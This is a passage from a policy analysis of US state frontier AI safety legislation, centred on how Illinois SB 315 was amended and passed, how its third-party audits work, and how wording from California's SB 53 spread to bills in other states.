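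The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) kept the title and most of the wording of Edly-Allen's SB 3312, but corrected its mention of California. It added a yearly audit and a section on whistleblowers, and adopted New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The framework requirement still followed California's, so a developer had to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but not in the detail New York required.

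Senate Democrats announced SB 315 on May 13 as part of a package of eight AI bills. Cunningham said they wanted to create a "de facto national standard" with California and New York, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate AI*. He estimated that the three states made up about 40 percent of the US AI market. He also said senators would "do the right thing" despite federal threats, which might include withholding broadband funding.

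The package kept child safety separate from the frontier provisions. SB 316, from Senator Laura Ellman, would require companies with companion chatbots to direct users who mention suicide or self-harm to crisis services. Illinois legislators had less reason than those in Nebraska and Tennessee to cut the frontier provisions, because they could vote on each bill separately.

An Anthropic representative testified for SB 315 on May 13, and the committee approved it unanimously. OpenAI and Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, also testified in support, according to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026). Wisor said that three leading companies had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

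The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, told the committee that he saw nothing in the text to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. He had a point, because the May 11 text said only that audits had to follow "best practices".

On May 19 Edly-Allen filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) that set standards for auditors and postponed the first audits by a year. Schweikert reports that the changes came from recommendations and requests by the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but does not specify which party sought which change. The standards for auditors clearly address Curran's complaint. New fees from large frontier developers would cover the emergency agency's costs, so the agency had an obvious reason to want them. New security rules for audits protect companies' secrets, which probably mattered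 to Anthropic.

The second amendment also added New York's requirement to file ownership statements, with the same daily fine for not filing them. Large frontier developers must file the statements with the agency starting January 1, 2027.

The Senate Executive Committee approved the second amendment 13 to 0 on May 20, with Curran voting yes, according to the committee's record in the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21 and sent SB 3312 and SB 3444 back to the Assignments Committee on May 22.

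The House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 on May 27, two weeks after the announcement (Daily Herald, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Pritzker said that evening that he looked forward to signing it. The bill had 91 sponsors, including Curran, ten other Republicans and Cunningham, who had introduced the OpenAI-backed bill. Illinois Senate Republicans later publicized the law on their website in *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

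At the signing in Chicago, which Anthropic representatives attended, Pritzker accused Congress and the president of being unwilling to pass similar legislation. Didech, the House sponsor, said the harms were not theoretical (Carson, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He cited an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. Neither would necessarily be large enough to count as a catastrophic risk under the act.

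### How the audit works

The final Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large frontier developer to choose and pay its own auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, so a cloud company that had invested in a developer could not audit it. The auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The state does not license or approve auditors.

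The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the act on frontier AI frameworks. This section requires the company to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, and send the state its summaries of risks from internal use. It also covers misleading statements and redactions. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so they are not directly part of the audit.

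Suppose a company's framework says it will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and that a senior safety official must approve the results before release. The auditor would check whether the tests took place and the official approved the results. The law also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules. But the auditor does not have to judge whether the tests were good enough or the model was safe.

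The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for this work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

In its report, the auditor says whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and may recommend improvements. It also explains its methods, names the staff involved and discloses their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General.

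A company that fails to get an audit can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Publishing an unfavorable report is not itself a violation, but the report could help the Attorney General find breaches of the company's framework, which are violations.

Legislators strengthened some parts of the audit during the session and weakened others:

| | SB 3261 | SB 315, May 11 text | SB 315, final law |
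|---|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor must point out unclear promises | Yes | No | No |
| Technical expertise | Required | Not mentioned | Required |
| Ban on other financial ties | No | No | Yes |
| Public sees | No required publication | Redacted report | Redacted report and summary |
| Attorney General sees on request | Unredacted report | Report with only the redactions federal law requires | Report with the company's permitted redactions |

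The last change, which got little attention, lets the company remove trade secrets and security details from the Attorney General's copy of the audit report too. Under the May 11 text, the Attorney General could have asked for a nearly complete report. Another clause keeps any unredacted audit reports the state holds out of public records, so the drafters evidently thought the state might get one some other way, perhaps through a lawsuit.

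The law also leaves out a useful requirement from SB 3261 and Didech's 2025 bill that auditors identify any promises too vague to check. SB 315 allows auditors to make recommendations, so they could still point out vague wording, but they are not required to.

New York's law requires no audits. Carson mistakenly wrote that it required a single audit when a company first became large enough to be covered.

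### Why the audits start in 2028

The May 11 text would have started audits on January 1, 2027. The second amendment moved both the audits and the duty to publish a framework to January 1, 2028. Nobody involved has publicly explained why audits begin in 2028. A company that becomes large enough later has 90 days before its audit duty begins.

The audit and framework requirements had to be delayed together, since an auditor cannot check compliance with a framework that a company does not yet have to publish. That does not explain why legislators delayed the framework requirement. SB 53 already required a framework, so most of the companies could have published the same document in Illinois with little extra work.

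The most likely explanation for the delay is that the audits needed more time. Critics had complained that there were no recognized standards for auditing frontier developers, and a bill that passed in May 2026 would have left only seven months to develop some. The delay may have been a compromise with Senate Republicans, companies or the emergency agency, but their requests are not public in enough detail to tell.

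The rest of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, although both Schweikert and the Daily Herald wrote that legislators had moved the effective date to 2028. Whistleblower protections and the duty to file ownership statements begin in January 2027, and the text gives no later date for reporting critical safety incidents or publishing transparency reports.

The public may also wait longer than expected to see an audit report. The law requires a company to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The 30-day publication period starts only when the company receives the report. If an auditor started in late 2028, the first report might not appear until 2029.

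### The whistleblower channel and local rules

Large frontier developers in Illinois must let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. This reporting channel covers the same employees and dangers as California's, with the same monthly updates. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

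Employees can also report outside the company, either through the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline or to the emergency agency. The hotline goes beyond California's law more clearly than the internal channel does, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* presents that channel as an addition. Other employees keep their rights under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law amends to cover reports of its violations.

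The act lists the violations that can lead to a fine, such as failing to report an incident, but it omits failing to set up the channel, which weakens enforcement of that requirement.

The drafters also made a mistake that could affect confidentiality. One clause exempts employees' reports from public records law if they were made "under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 deals with duties under other laws. The error entered SB 315 with the second amendment. Section 30 was the whistleblower section in both SB 3261 and Didech's 2025 bill, so whoever wrote the clause was probably working from one of those bills or a related draft.

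The act also bars Illinois cities and counties from regulating frontier models. The state's constitution gives many local governments broad powers, known as home rule, but lets the legislature reserve a subject for the state. The clause covers only frontier models, although Davis Wright Tremaine says the act prohibits local governments from regulating AI. Chicago could not add its own framework requirement for OpenAI, but the clause would not stop it from regulating, for example, a simple program that screens job applicants. California's law has a similar ban, while New York's does not mention local rules.

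### Objections to the audits

Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, told legislators that audits were an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. Most startups would be exempt, because only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue need an audit. Kudon replied that $500 million would become less remarkable as the industry grew. Even if he is right, a company with that much revenue can afford a lawyer.

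He had a better argument about open models. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model might count as a frontier developer, because the definition counts the computing power used for both the original training and later changes toward a model's total. Edly-Allen tried to clarify who was responsible for a modified model in her second amendment, but on May 21, the day of the Senate vote, she filed another *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) that deleted the clarification. The final law is therefore about as unclear on this point as California's. A small company that did qualify would have only the lighter duties and would not need an audit.

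Kudon also complained that the audits broke an understanding. He told legislators that "three states all following the same framework" had been the principle for the first year of frontier AI legislation. It isn't clear from Schweikert's account who had agreed to this. Legislators did speak of a shared standard, and Schweikert reports that industry lobbyists had urged them to create one. But the American Innovators Network had not supported the framework from the start, having pressed Hochul to reject the RAISE Act only months earlier. New York also already differed from California on fines, deadlines and its regulator's powers.

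Edly-Allen answered that the audits were meant to ensure compliance. In the House, Didech said the support of several companies showed they were able and willing to work under the bill, according to the news service The Center Square. His reply weakens the claim that breaking an understanding caused much harm, though it does not disprove that there was one. OpenAI, which wanted states to pass matching laws, supported the bill with the audits included.

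Kudon told House members that no company in the United States was accredited to audit frontier models. Wisor replied that small firms specializing in AI evaluation and traditional auditors such as Deloitte and KPMG could do the work. Both may be right, because firms can have relevant skills before anyone has agreed on what a good audit involves or who is qualified to sign one.

Ninia Linero, a representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, said on May 20 that Illinois would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails. She spoke after Edly-Allen had filed the second amendment, so the new qualifications had not satisfied TechNet.

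The final law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where professional bodies have spent decades writing detailed rules. Auditors of frontier AI have far fewer rules to follow. The Center for American Entrepreneurship warned in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) that audits without a trusted framework could be inconsistent or even meaningless. The group lists Meta and Amazon among its corporate advisers, but the concern is reasonable.

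Still, the auditor has an easier job than Linero suggested, because whether a company ran a test it had promised to run is mostly a question of fact. Judging whether it took "appropriate" precautions is much more subjective. That problem comes from California's choice to let companies write their own standards, and the clarity check in SB 3261 would have exposed it.

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had the opposite worry, that modest requirements might become the long-term norm instead of leading to stronger ones. He told Schweikert that the bill was a positive development but still a low baseline.

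### Where the audit came from

The evidence suggests that copying, advocacy and company support all played a part in Illinois. Copying explains most of the text. The stray mention of California in SB 3312 shows that its drafters worked from SB 53, and Edly-Allen then used most of SB 3312 for SB 315. She or her staff could have done that without help, and could have copied the ownership statements and the 72-hour deadline from New York's law.

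The audit requirement came from a different source. Didech proposed yearly audits and an anonymous internal channel in February 2025, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). A House committee approved that bill in March, but it stalled in April, according to LegiPlex's *Illinois House Bill HB3506*. He tried again in 2026 with HB 4705 and then became the House sponsor of SB 315. The mistaken reference to Section 30 is further evidence that the drafters used his earlier bills or SB 3261.

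The Secure AI Project probably helped too. It requested changes to SB 315, defended the audits at the hearings, and had lobbied for the Utah and Nebraska bills that share wording with SB 3261. Neither the group nor the sponsors have said publicly who first suggested adding an audit to Edly-Allen's bill. Didech is the safest person to credit, since his proposal came first and he had kept pursuing the idea for more than a year.

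Anthropic is another possible source of the audit requirement, because it had backed SB 3261, which included audits, a month before SB 315 appeared. It had a commercial reason to support such a rule, since compliance costs less for a company that already does much of the work. According to WAND's *AI regulation*, the company said that the bill drew on practices the leading labs already followed voluntarily and helped set a baseline for every developer. But Anthropic's support for a bill in 2026 cannot have inspired Didech's 2025 audit clause.

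OpenAI is a less likely source of the audit requirement. SB 3444 did not include one, and OpenAI publicly praised the idea later. After the signing, Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, wrote in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* that the audits made the law more rigorous than its predecessors. She called the result "reverse federalism in action", the company's term for its strategy of building a national standard through state laws.

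Support from both companies probably made the bill easier to pass, especially among Republicans, but it may not have been necessary. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2025 without their support, and Democrats controlled both chambers in Illinois. The companies' support may have mattered more to Governor Pritzker. Governor Hochul faced months of lobbying before she rewrote New York's bill, while Pritzker endorsed SB 315 within hours of the House vote.

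The late amendments also differed from those in New York. They delayed the audits and limited what the Attorney General could see, which companies would have welcomed. They also required auditors to have technical expertise and no financial ties to the developer. Legislators did not cut the bill back to match SB 53, and they did not give OpenAI the protection from lawsuits that it had supported in April. The final law expressly preserves existing rights to sue.

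Didech would have preferred Congress to act. "The states shouldn't be doing this," he told NBC News. The Center for American Entrepreneurship quoted the interview in arguing against his bill.

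## Which clauses spread, and to how many states

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law. Since the start of 2025, legislators in eight states have introduced at least 15 bills about how developers of the most powerful models handle catastrophic risk. Nearly all the bills introduced after California finished SB 53 copy it, and most of the earlier ones are based on SB 1047. Few bills follow the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed.

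### Fifteen bills in eight states

The table counts the House and Senate versions of a bill as one bill. It lists a replacement text separately if that text has a different source. The closest source is the text whose wording a bill mainly follows.

| Bill | Introduced | Sponsor's party | Closest source | Main additions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | Democrat | SB 1047 | Transparency reports | Law |
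| Massachusetts S. 37 | January 2025 | Democrat | SB 1047 | State AI fund | Replaced by S. 2630 |
| Illinois HB 3506 | February 2025 | Democrat | SB 1047 | Regular public risk reports | Stalled |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Democrat | SB 1047 | Rule for distilled models | Signed, then replaced |
| Michigan HB 4668 | June 2025 | Republican | Illinois HB 3506 | Little of substance | Stalled |
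| Massachusetts S. 2630 | October 2025 | Democrat | SB 53 | State AI fund | Not passed |
| New York S. 8828 | January 2026 | Democrat | SB 53 | Oversight office, 72-hour incident reports | Law |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | January 2026 | Republican | SB 53 | Child protection plan | Rewritten, then killed |
| Utah HB 286 | January 2026 | Republican | SB 53 | Child protection plan | Died in the House |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | January 2026 | Republican | SB 53 | Child protection plan | Narrowed to chatbots, not passed |
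| Illinois SB 3312 | February 2026 | Democrat | SB 53 | Little of substance | Replaced by SB 315 |
| Illinois HB 4705 (SB 3261) | Early 2026 | Democrat | SB 53 | Child protection plan, third-party audit, ban on risky releases | Not passed |
| Illinois SB 3444 | February 2026 | Democrat | June RAISE Act | Protection from lawsuits | Not passed |
| Illinois SB 315 | May 2026 | Democrat | SB 53 | Third-party audit, 72-hour incident reports | Law |
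| Massachusetts S. 3224 (bond bill) | July 2026 | Democrat | SB 53 | Third-party audit, independent evaluation | In negotiation |

Republicans sponsored four of these bills, counting Storer's in Nebraska, where the legislature is officially nonpartisan. None of the four became law, which is unusual for AI legislation. *The State of State AI*, a Future of Privacy Forum report (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), found that Republicans introduced nearly 41 percent of the AI bills signed in 2025, although Democrats introduced more than three quarters of all AI bills.

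Frontier bills are a small part of state AI legislation. Gluck and colleagues tracked 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could affect private companies' AI work, and classified 2.9 percent of them, or about six, as frontier or foundation model bills. The table also lists six for 2025.

Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an article by the startup advocacy group Engine. The table's nine bills from 2026 are about 0.6 percent of that total. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, gives a lower total of nearly 1,200 bills, 150 of them enacted, but the nine bills are still less than 1 percent of it.

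The drop from 2.9 to 0.6 percent comes from a difference in which AI bills were counted, so it isn't evidence that legislators lost interest. Gluck and colleagues left out bills that mention AI only in passing, and noted that other trackers had counted more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Frontier bills were also about 0.6 percent of that larger 2025 total. Chatbot bills spread much further. Engine counted close to 100 of them in 34 states in 2026, and at least a dozen became law.

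### Partial adoptions and borderline cases

Other counts of frontier bills are higher because they use a looser definition. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has a code for provisions that apply only to foundation, frontier or general-purpose models. On March 3, 2026, 15 entries in 11 states had that code. Three of those states, Connecticut, Virginia and Vermont, are not in the table above.

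Connecticut's SB 5 is the most important of these because it became law. Engine says it regulates frontier model developers, creates a regulatory sandbox (a program for testing products under relaxed rules), and adds rules on chatbots and youth safety. Yet in the same article, Engine calls Illinois the third state to enact frontier safety legislation aimed at catastrophic risks. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the think tank AEI, also names only California, New York and Illinois. Connecticut was probably left out because its law puts some duties on frontier developers without adopting the main parts of SB 53, so it is best counted as a partial adoption.

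Virginia's HB 713 and its Senate version, SB 365, were narrower still. IAPP sorts legal duties into twelve types, such as risk assessments and third-party reviews, and recorded one type for the Virginia bills and three for SB 53. The Virginia bills were not copies of SB 53, though they may have borrowed one idea from the frontier laws.

Vermont's H.341 was much broader than the California-style bills and fits better with general AI regulation. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites it as an example of a bill that covers both the risks of foundation models and those of automated decisions about people, which legislators often treat separately.

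Louisiana's SB 474 is harder to classify. The only Louisiana bill on IAPP's list is HB 230, a generative AI bill, but IAPP last updated the list six days before the state's 2026 session opened, so SB 474's absence is weak evidence of what it contains. AEI does not count Louisiana among the states with a frontier law, so the bill did not add a fourth state to that group. The table omits SB 474 and Rhode Island's H 5224, which Gluck and colleagues mention in one sentence as similar to the California and New York bills.

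### The same definition in California and Utah

Calling one bill a copy of another requires a close comparison of their texts. The next table compares the definitions of catastrophic risk in SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, and the first substitute of HB 286, from the Utah Legislature. The elements are listed in SB 53's order.

| Element | SB 53 | Utah HB 286 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | "foreseeable and material" | Same words |
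| Developer's activity | "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" | Same words |
| Causal link | "will materially contribute to" | Same words |
| Scale | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same figures, moved to a definition of "catastrophic loss" |
| Weapons of mass destruction | "expert-level assistance" | "assistance" |
| Conduct without human oversight | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion, or theft "by false pretense" | Same list, but theft "by deception" |
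| Loss of control | Evading the developer or user | Same |
| Exclusions | Information available elsewhere; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Same three, in the same order |

Every element of California's definition has a counterpart in Utah's, in the same order, and the first 22 words are identical. Two drafters working independently would not write the same 22 words and then add the same three exclusions, though they might both choose a threshold of 50 deaths or think of biological weapons and cyberattacks. California finished its text four months before Utah's bill appeared, so California cannot have copied Utah.

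Some differences only adapt the definition to Utah law, which the bill cites when listing the crimes. Others could change the meaning. Utah's definition omits "expert-level", so it could cover a model that gives basic help with a weapon, if that help contributes materially to a catastrophe. Utah also moved the phrase about human oversight to the end of its list of crimes, so a court could read the phrase as applying only to those crimes. A cyberattack would then count even if a person supervised it.

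The comparison proves that Utah's drafters copied the definition, but not where they got it. New York legislators introduced their chapter amendment, *A. 9449*, before Utah's HB 286, and it contains the same definition. Utah's drafters could have taken the definition from California, from New York, or from a draft that someone gave them.

Other parts of HB 286 suggest that it draws on several texts. The bill exempts universities doing academic research, as both versions of New York's law do but SB 53 does not. It also prohibits misleading "omissions", a word that appears in the June RAISE Act and Illinois HB 3506 but not in the equivalent clauses of SB 53 or New York's final law. Shared wording cannot show who combined these provisions, or whether Fiefia knew where each came from.

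### Which source bill served as the template

The final text of SB 53 is the main template. Legislators introduced ten of the bills in the table after California finished that text, and nine of the ten, from six other states, follow it more closely than any other text. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is now in all three states' laws.

SB 1047 was the main template before that, even though Newsom had vetoed it. Massachusetts S. 37 copied it openly, and Illinois HB 3506 contains wording left over from it. HB 3506 regulates "foundation models" and "critical risk", but its definition of an employee includes people who work on "critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives". Those are SB 1047's terms, as LegiPlex's summary of that bill shows, and HB 3506 does not define them. Michigan's drafters, who used a version of the Illinois bill, replaced the phrase with "a critical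 risk".

Few bills copied the June RAISE Act. In the table, only Illinois SB 3444 follows it, using its definition of critical harm to protect developers from lawsuits. A Minnesota bill, HF 4532, is closer to the original's purpose. According to the AI-generated summary in track.mn's *HF4532*, it includes New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases, 72-hour incident reports and fines of $10 million and $30 million. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue. Its sponsors introduced it on March 23, 2026, four days before Hochul signed the amendment that repealed New York's June version.

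The table leaves out Minnesota's bill because it drops New York's thresholds and so regulates AI generally, not just frontier models. It covers anyone who has trained at least one AI model, and sets the threshold for critical harm at about 25 people or $1 million. A small company whose model someone used in a large fraud might fall under rules written for companies like OpenAI.

Some of the copying started outside California. In March 2025, SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In July, Wiener added a duty to publish safety plans. HB 3506 had proposed such a duty in February, and the two texts share some wording, including a requirement that a developer explain how it "excludes certain foundation models from being covered by its safety and security protocol". The California Assembly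 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) contains the July wording.

Wiener's staff might have borrowed from Illinois, but the two bills seem more likely to share an unpublished draft, because their definitions of "critical risk" already matched in March. Both listed weapons, cyberattacks, crimes with limited human intervention and loss of control, in that order, with thresholds of more than 100 people or $1 billion. Either way, "California-style" describes the version that became law better than the origin of all its ideas.

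### Thresholds and incident lists

The compute threshold of 10^26 operations is the most widely copied number in these bills. The clear exceptions are Illinois HB 3506 and Michigan HB 4668, which measure computing by its cost in dollars, as SB 53 did in March 2025.

Under New York's June RAISE Act, a frontier model generally had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Illinois's SB 3444 replaces "and" with "or", so exceeding either threshold is enough. That change would have let more companies claim protection from lawsuits in Illinois, whereas in New York it would have put more companies under the act's duties.

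California's casualty and revenue thresholds changed before other states copied them. The March and July drafts of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final act lowered it to more than 50. In July, the Assembly privacy committee proposed exempting companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare smaller startups, and the final act raised that figure to $500 million. New York, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Utah and Illinois used the final figures in 2025 or 2026. A threshold of 100 casualties in a bill is therefore a sign that its drafters worked from an older text or from the original RAISE Act.

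The list of critical safety incidents changed more from state to state. The July draft of SB 53 counted any unauthorized access to model weights, but the final act counted only cases that caused death or injury. New York and Illinois kept that limit. Sponsors in Utah and Nebraska removed it, but their bills failed, so no state's list yet includes a theft of weights that has not hurt anyone.

### Liability and shutdown duties

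SB 1047's strictest provisions spread to a few bills, but no state law contains them now. Its ban on unreasonably risky releases reappeared in Massachusetts S. 37, the June version of New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 3261 and Minnesota HF 4532. Massachusetts lawmakers removed the ban when they switched to SB 53's text, New York's chapter amendment repealed it, and the Illinois and Minnesota bills did not pass.

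The duty to take reasonable care became weaker as drafters reused it. SB 1047 would have created a new duty. Illinois HB 3506 only gave courts four things to consider when deciding whether a developer had broken its existing duty under common law:

- how good its safety protocol was and how closely it followed it;
- how its risk management compared with that of similar developers;
- how responsibly it informed the public of the risks;
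- whether the benefit to society outweighed the risk.

Michigan's bill left the list out. SB 3444 then took the opposite approach, making a published protocol a protection against liability. None of the three states' laws includes a special duty of care or this protection, so liability still depends on each state's general law.

The shutdown requirement disappeared sooner. S. 37 copied it in January 2025. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a much milder version for SB 53 that would only have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The final act left out even this requirement. Gluck and colleagues report that many critics had called full shutdown technically challenging and harmful to open-source development. A disclosure rule would have avoided most of these problems, so they do not fully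 explain why California also dropped the milder version.

### How audits came back

Audit requirements spread further than the other provisions California dropped. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits and let the Attorney General request the unredacted report. HB 3506 proposed a similar audit in February 2025, and a Michigan bill copied it in June.

SB 53 briefly had an audit requirement too. In July 2025, the Assembly privacy committee proposed yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The committee presented the audits as a way to carry out the working group's advice on third-party assessment. They would have started only in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The final act does not require them. According to a September analysis by the California State Assembly, trade groups such as TechNet still opposed SB 53 unless legislators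 amended it, but that does not show that they got the audit requirement removed.

Illinois then enacted an audit requirement that starts in 2028, two years earlier than California's abandoned version. The New York and Illinois laws repeat most of California's SB 53, so the new material in each is a fairly small part of the text. The GW Regulatory Studies Center calls the three states' laws "an intentionally coordinated set", in which California covers transparency, New York adds incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois adds audits. That description makes the laws sound more complementary than they are, since California already required incident reports.

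The audit requirements that later bills revived are also narrower than SB 1047's. Auditors under SB 1047 would have checked compliance with the bill's safety duties, including the duty to take reasonable care, so they would have had to judge whether a company's precautions were good enough. Auditors under the later bills would mainly check whether a company followed its own published plan. Of the bills in the table, only the Massachusetts bond bill would also require outsiders to assess the danger of the models themselves.

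### California's 2026 bills

California took up third-party assessment again in 2026 but did not make it mandatory. In September, Newsom signed SB 813, by Democratic Senator Jerry McNerney. The law creates a voluntary system in which the state designates "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office. These organizations must have relevant expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess.

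According to Gluck and colleagues, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers a reason to take part by letting them use a certified audit as a defense in civil lawsuits. McNerney's summary of the signed law does not mention this defense. If legislators removed it, developers would take part mainly for their reputation or because customers asked for an assessment.

Newsom also signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. An earlier analysis from the California Legislature defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires. SB 53 requires no audits, so under that definition the registry alone would not lead to an audit of a frontier developer.

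California's new system may still help Illinois, where critics had complained of a lack of standards for auditors. SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating verification organizations, according to CalMatters. Illinois's audit duty begins the same day. A California-approved organization could offer its services in Illinois, though it would have to meet Illinois's rules on expertise and financial ties.

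Virginia is considering the same model. Its HB 797, which became law in 2026, directs a legislative commission to study whether independent verification organizations could assess AI systems against best practices.

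## Who spread the bills

A bill's wording can show which text its drafters copied, but seldom who persuaded them to copy it. Safety advocates, legislators and AI companies all helped spread the frontier bills, at different stages. Advocates probably did the most to get bills introduced in Republican states and to bring back third-party audits. Legislators in Democratic states could do much of the copying of SB 53 themselves. The companies had the most influence over what governors signed.

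### How policies spread between governments

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence that policies spread in four ways. Officials may learn that a policy worked elsewhere. They may compete, adopting or avoiding a rule because of how their neighbors' rules affect the local economy. They may imitate a government they want to resemble, without much regard for what the policy does. Or a higher level of government may coerce them, for example by threatening to withhold money.

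Almost none of the early copying happened because states had seen SB 53's results. The law took effect in January 2026, a month after Hochul proposed copying it and in the same month that legislators introduced the Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills. Nobody knew yet whether the law had made any model safer. Legislators could learn only about the politics, such as that California's governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, was willing to sign SB 53.

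Economic competition usually makes officials wary of adopting a rule their neighbors lack. But it can also encourage them to copy a neighbor's rule when matching rules benefit everyone, as in Shipan and Volden's example of uniform infrastructure. Industry groups argued for aligning New York with California on the same grounds. That argument explains Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act much better than it explains the version the legislature had passed.

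Imitation does not explain the bills' spread well. In the antismoking study, smaller cities were more likely to imitate, and the effect of imitation was short-lived. New York and Illinois, by contrast, are among the largest states, and both changed California's text. Coercion mostly worked against the bills, as when White House officials urged Fiefia to abandon Utah's HB 286.

Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, which is the degree to which policies become more alike. The distinction is useful for judging OpenAI's role because if a company asked two governors separately for the same text, their states' laws would converge even if neither governor cared what the other had done.

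### Model bills and legislators without staff

The best-known source of copied state bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group in which companies and legislators draft model bills together. ALEC claimed that legislators introduced 826 bills based on its proposals in 2009, and that 115 became law. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, argues that legislators rely on model bills when they sympathize with business and lack the time and staff to write their own. Using leaked ALEC documents and a survey of legislators, both from 1995, he found that ALEC bills were more likely to become law where legislators spent less time on legislation and had fewer resources.

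Besides supplying bill text, ALEC answers research requests and sends expert witnesses to hearings. Tommy Thompson, who later became governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he brought home ideas from ALEC meetings and would "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) compared nearly 400 bills on 12 policies and found that less professional legislatures, which tend to have shorter sessions and smaller budgets, copied more text from states that had acted earlier. The most likely reason was a lack of money for staff, though the paper's evidence for this was inconclusive. In one example, Missouri's governor vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model bill. The stray reference to California in Illinois SB 3312 is the same kind of mistake.

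This research fits the Republican states fairly well. Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee have part-time legislatures, and Encode and the Secure AI Project offered polls, expert witnesses and probably draft text to sponsors. It fits New York and Massachusetts less well, because both reproduced all twelve of SB 53's definitions despite having full-time legislatures with more staff.

Even well-staffed legislatures may need help with frontier AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that policymakers often struggle with AI because their technical expertise is limited, and that 31 states had set up committees to study it. But limited expertise doesn't explain what happened in New York, where the legislature had already written a bill before Hochul proposed replacing it.

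Some sponsors were experienced legislators. Lightner chaired a committee in Michigan, and Zachary was deputy speaker of Tennessee's House. Research on ALEC bills conflicts about which legislators are more likely to introduce them. Hertel-Fernandez found it was junior legislators outside the leadership, but *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) describes work by Mary Kroeger that found it was more experienced ones.

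Heavy copying may also make laws less effective. In a study of organ donor registration, Joshua Jansa found about a 12 percent reduction in success, according to Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022). Hansen and colleagues worry that text written for one state may not suit another. That should be a smaller problem for frontier laws, which regulate the same few companies everywhere.

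### What text comparisons can show

Jansa and Garrett scored how closely state laws matched one another and interest groups' model bills, on a scale from 0 to 1. They studied restrictions on insurance coverage for abortion and "stand your ground" laws on self-defense. Oklahoma's self-defense law scored 0.948 against ALEC's model. For both policies, an interest group was at the center of the copying network, and most states borrowed less from one another than from that group.

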